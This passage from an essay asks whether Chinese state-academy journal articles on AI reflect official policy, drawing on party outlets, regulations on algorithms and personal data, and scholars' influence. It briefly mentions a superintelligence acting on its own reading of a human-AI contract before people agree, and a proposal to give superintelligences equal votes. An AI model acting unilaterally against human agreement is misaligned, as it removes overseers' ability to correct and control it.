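Yang and Li's supplement to the report no longer mentions Abraham. It makes trust depend on whether people can understand a system's grounds for a decision, intervene in it and trace responsibility for harm, and it gives humans the final say. This is clearly better than unconditional trust, but it again assumes that people can stop the system. In the main report, Yang and colleagues are franker about the possibility that they cannot. They write that humanity might sign a contract with ASI and find that every line "remains open to reinterpretation".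 They reply that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it. That is true when the parties need each other's consent, but a superintelligence could act on its own reading before anyone else had agreed to it.

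## Whether publication signals an official position

The publication of articles on AI in the journal probably shows only that the authorities tolerate the subject and that reviewers respected the scholarship. Although the journal is the flagship of a ministry-rank state academy, this interpretation fits the articles much better than official approval does. The articles are still useful as evidence of what the authorities tolerate.

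### The case for official approval

Gao Xiang, the president and Party secretary of CASS, opened a conference on academic journals in Beijing in May 2025, attended by editors from nearly a hundred journals. According to the conference report, *AI Empowers the High-Quality Development of Academic Journals* (2025), he said that journals have the task of guiding the direction of scholarship and called them a key link in building China's "independent knowledge system", the official term for a social science with its own Chinese concepts. Jin Minqing, Party secretary and editor-in-chief of the press that publishes *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue*, told the same conference that the press stands for political correctness and high scholarship.

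With those priorities, the press would presumably reject an article it thought politically wrong. But Gao also said that journals should encourage innovation, spread frontier ideas and promote exchange among scholars, which is difficult if they print only one opinion. He mainly discussed how AI is changing the way scholars produce and publish their work. The reported speech does not commit CASS to a view of what AI is.

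The state also funds research on AI. The National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences' *2026 Call for Late-Stage Funding Applications* offers about 250,000 yuan for an ordinary project and 350,000 for a major one, mostly for scholarly books that are nearly finished. Its priorities include the development and governance of AI. The call requires applicants to keep to the correct political direction and local offices to check that they do.

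This shows that the government wants research on AI, but not which conclusions it wants. AI is one item in a long list that also includes the market economy, the rule of law, culture and national security, and the office invites work on frontier questions in every discipline. Philosophers could apply whether they think superintelligence would be a subject or a tool.

A journal's prestige also guides scholars, though more subtly. Zhang (2026), in *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, calls academic evaluation a "baton" and a "weathervane" because it steers scholars toward certain topics and methods. Zhang Donggang is the Party secretary of Renmin University, and the essay appeared on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. An article in the leading general journal probably encourages other academics to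 write on the same subject. But Zhang also lists judging an article by its journal as one of the abuses of the present system, and treating publication as a sign of official approval is a similar mistake.

### What party outlets print about AI

Yang Qingfeng's article argues that superintelligence would be a new agent and an "other". This main point conflicts with what officials and party outlets say about AI, which suggests that publication does not mean approval. In June 2026, seven months after the article appeared, the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* ran a set of essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. In the first, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, calls AI a new kind of "production tool" without consciousness, value judgment or moral responsibility of its own. He says that understanding AI begins with giving up the myth that it is something like a subject.

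The contrast is less sharp in the details. Yang Jianlei also writes that industrial machines have evolved from tools that carry out orders into cooperating agents that perceive and decide. This is close to Yang Qingfeng's idea of a technological rupture, although Yang Jianlei doesn't draw the same conclusion. In the second essay, Wang Xiaowei warns against seeing AI as an ordinary technical upgrade, because it is changing the basic human situation.

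The editors of *Hongqi Wengao* invited three scholars to write from different angles and offered the essays for readers' reference, so even in a party journal, publication does not always make an essay doctrine. Better evidence of the editors' position is their own note, in which they ask people to keep their status as subjects and to seek harmony between humans and machines.

A harsher criticism appeared shortly before Yang Qingfeng's article. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (Backer, 2025) reproduces an essay that Shi Ying, a professor at Northwest A&F University, published on 25 October 2025 in *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper run by the Party. Shi argues that all of AI's functions come from human algorithms, so even an agent that can perceive, decide and act remains a tool. He objects to social scientists who give AI a personality or treat it as a legal subject, and says they show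 a lack of basic scientific literacy.

The newspaper ran this under the heading of the "independent knowledge system", the same project that Gao Xiang had assigned to journals in May. The next month, Gao's own academy published a philosopher who sees a degree of subjecthood in a robot-control model. The two pieces probably did not both express the official view of what AI is. More likely, there was no settled view that editors had to follow.

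There is more agreement about who should control AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep it "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Xi had already taken this position in 2018, when he demanded AI that is safe, reliable and controllable (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

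The demand for human control is about what people should do, and it doesn't settle what AI is. Ordinary tools don't need a summit to keep them under control. Yang Qingfeng rejects the view that AI is a tool, but he shares the aim of human control, since he wants a superintelligence to shut down when humans tell it to. He and his Fudan colleagues later proposed giving superintelligences equal votes, which is harder to reconcile with human control, but they did so in a separate report, not in the journal.

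The journal has also published conflicting views. Han welcomed technological changes to human beings, while Sun warned of a new alienation. Officials could have approved of the debate, but they can hardly have adopted both positions. Official language can also accompany disagreement. Marxism Research Network's *2025 Development Report on Philosophical Research* describes Chinese philosophers as guided by Xi Jinping Thought, then reports a dispute in which Li He criticizes advocates of "Chinese-language philosophy", including Han. The report also discusses Sun's work on social contradictions in the intelligent era. Han and Sun were evidently still respectable years after their articles on AI, whichever of them was closer to the official view.

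### How to trace a rule back to a scholar

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, starts from finished regulations instead of academic articles. He traces a term or requirement back through the bureaucracy, public debate, Party ideology and the events that created the problem it addresses. Scholars take part in the public debate, along with journalists, companies and think tanks. Officials may use their ideas, and some provisions can be traced to academics.

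Sheehan finds the debate on AI regulation unusually open, perhaps because the questions are new and technical and few interests are entrenched. The limits of debate on Taiwan, by contrast, are extremely narrow. The openness on AI supports the second interpretation, that publication signals toleration, but this toleration has limits. Sheehan thinks that few people in the debate will go against Party ideology and that policymakers will not consider proposals that contradict Xi's stated wishes.

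*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) looks to state media for signs of what the Party itself wants. It treats the number of times a term appears in state-run newspapers as a rough measure of the Party's interest. The arguments in those articles suggest how the Party is thinking about the subject.

Sheehan's best example of outside influence is the term "deep synthesis", which means AI-generated or AI-altered content. The technology company Tencent popularized it as a milder alternative to "deepfakes", and regulators put it in the title of their 2022 rules. Sheehan could trace the term because it was rare and had a known promoter. In another example, a 2020 magazine article used research by labor sociologists to show how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger. The public was outraged, and within about a year regulators had added protections for these workers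 to their rules on recommendation algorithms.

### Ding Xiaodong and the regulation of algorithms

Ding Xiaodong, a legal scholar at Renmin University, has written for the journal on regulating algorithms and makes proposals specific enough to compare with Chinese law. In *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, which gives the argument in English, Ding (2022) argues that the law should regulate algorithms because they are not neutral, but that each of the three usual methods runs into problems if regulators apply it mechanically.

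One method is to make companies disclose their algorithms. This may be technically impossible or uninformative, and it can expose trade secrets. It can also help people cheat, since a spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that get past it. Another method is to give individuals rights over their data, but people find these rights hard to use, and very strong rights could stop useful algorithms from working. The last is to ban discrimination by algorithms. Ding points out that people discriminate too and that treating everyone identically may not produce equality.

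Ding proposes regulating by context, with rules that depend on who uses the algorithm, on whom and in what field. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, might owe the applicant an explanation that a music app does not owe a listener. Regulators would still use disclosure, data rights and bans on discrimination, but in different ways for different cases.

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and the law took effect that November. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022.

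| Issue | Ding | 2021 law | 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Different rules for different contexts | Personal information in general | Online recommendation algorithms |
| Openness | Disclosure only where it is feasible and useful | A right to know how others handle one's data | Filings in a government registry, and an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights |
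| Control by individuals | Useful within limits | Rights to see, copy, correct, delete and transfer data | Options to turn off recommendations and delete personal tags |
| Discrimination | No single standard for every case | Stronger controls on automated decisions and unfair pricing | A ban on unreasonable price discrimination |

The 2022 rules are the closer match. They deal with one family of algorithms, and the registry works algorithm by algorithm. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. Companies file with the government and the public sees only a limited version, which reduces two risks that worry Ding: exposing trade secrets and enabling cheating. Users can also turn recommendations off, an option that CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* presents as a world first. This resembles Ding's proposal in *User Profiling,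 Personalized Recommendation and Personal Information Protection* that users should have a right to know about personalized recommendation and to refuse it.

The 2021 law is further from Ding's position. It relies heavily on individual data rights, which Ding thinks people will struggle to use. Its definition of personal information excludes anonymized data, whereas Ding wanted to include anonymous records of online behavior and give them a special kind of protection. This difference may be smaller in practice, because the law covers records that could be used to identify a person.

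The resemblances do not show that Ding influenced either text. The English paper came out in November 2022, after both texts, so a case for influence would have to rest on Ding's Chinese writings. Other scholars held similar views, so a regulator could have found this approach in several places. Shen Weiwei of the China University of Political Science and Law argued in *The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle* that transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary, and preferred holding companies accountable afterward. A Chinese legal essay translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends different rules for different types and degrees of harm.

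The regulators also had their own reasons. Sheehan traces the 2022 rules to a conflict over Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by algorithm. Its founder said in December 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, soon published a rebuttal. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row. By 2019, the CAC had a technical committee working on the problem. The Party worried mainly about losing control over which news people saw, which is not one of Ding's main concerns.

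The 2021 law's provisions on unfair pricing have another likely source, the government's effort to bring order to the platform economy. Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun make this connection in *A New Chapter under the Spotlight*, where they compare the final law with its second draft and find that the legislature strengthened these provisions late.

A drafter citing Ding, or an unusual phrase of Ding's in the final text, would be better evidence. The consultation record might also help. The CAC invited comments on the draft of the 2022 rules until 26 September 2021 (translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster 2021, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). If Ding proposed a change then and the final text included it, that would be much stronger evidence than a general similarity.

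### An article whose position entered the Civil Code

The strongest case for influence involves an article on personal data that isn't specifically about AI. In June 2019, the journal published Wang Cheng's article on how civil law should protect personal information, in the same issue as Han's essay on humanism. Wang Qinghua, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, cites Wang Cheng's article in *A Systematic Interpretation of the Right to Personal Information* as an example of the private-law position. Supporters of this position wanted people to protect their data mainly by suing, as they would over an injury to their reputation or property. Opponents preferred public law, under which the state has a duty to protect the data, and some scholars wanted both.

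Wang Qinghua, a specialist, writes that China's Civil Code eventually absorbed the private-law view argued in the journal, resulting in the code's chapter on privacy and personal information. But Wang credits the view, not the article, and also cites a 2018 article from another periodical in support of that view. According to Sheehan, a legislative subcommittee was already debating changes to the code in spring 2019, before the June issue appeared. The article may have helped the drafters, or it may have defended a choice they were already inclined to make.

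The 2021 law then moved in the opposite direction. According to Wang Qinghua, it treats control over personal information as a new public-law right and works together with the Civil Code. A reader who took Wang Cheng's article as the official position in June 2019 would have been about half right.

### Whether the authors advise the government

An article may be worth reading more closely for clues to policy if its author advises the government. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist who has written for the journal on AI and state governance, has served on the eight-member national committee on AI governance, according to an author's note on the website of the Dutch bookseller Donner. The committee, which is connected to the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. Under the norms, humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate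 responsibility for it.

Gao's committee membership makes it more likely that officials knew Gao's ideas, but an article signed by Gao is not a committee document. The committee's principles and norms are also general guidance, and the Ministry of Science and Technology did not sign the binding rules on recommendation algorithms.

Influence can also run from the government to the scholar. In a 2026 article on computational political science, Gao, now at Fudan University, presents this new discipline as a response to the state's Digital China strategy and wants politics to lead computing. If an author starts from a government strategy, a later policy that resembles the article may come from that strategy rather than from the article.

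There is less evidence about the others. The author notes for Han and Yang Qingfeng mention no advisory work, but such notes are short. Ding and Wang Liming published a commentary on the 2021 law that November, praising it as a "Chinese solution" for digital law. Law professors often explain new statutes, so the commentary is not evidence that either helped draft this one.

Sheehan's list of especially notable scholars in the AI governance debate includes neither Gao nor Ding. He names Zhang Linghan, Xue Lan, Liang Zheng and Sun Ping, who works at CASS and whose team interviewed platform workers. The list is short and dates from 2023, but it suggests that scholars' influence on AI policy does not come from writing for the journal.

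### How much of the debate the journal prints

The journal publishes only a small part of what Chinese academics write about AI ethics. *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, covers 1,442 journal articles on the subject from 2015 to 2024, with 844 from authors at Chinese institutions and 598 from authors in the European Union. Jiang used a language model to identify the topics in each article and corrected the results against 78 hand-labeled papers.

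Han's and Sun's articles date from those years. If the journal published 20 articles on AI ethics in that period, they would equal about 2.4% of Jiang's Chinese total. The true share would probably be smaller, because Jiang searched selected indexes for particular terms and must have missed some Chinese articles.

Some of the journal's themes are common elsewhere. In a review of earlier research, Jiang finds that Chinese scholars discuss whether AI might behave in ways that people cannot understand or control, so Yang Qingfeng's worry about superintelligence is less unusual than his answer to it. A researcher would have to look mainly at other periodicals to find out whether many Chinese scholars share that answer.
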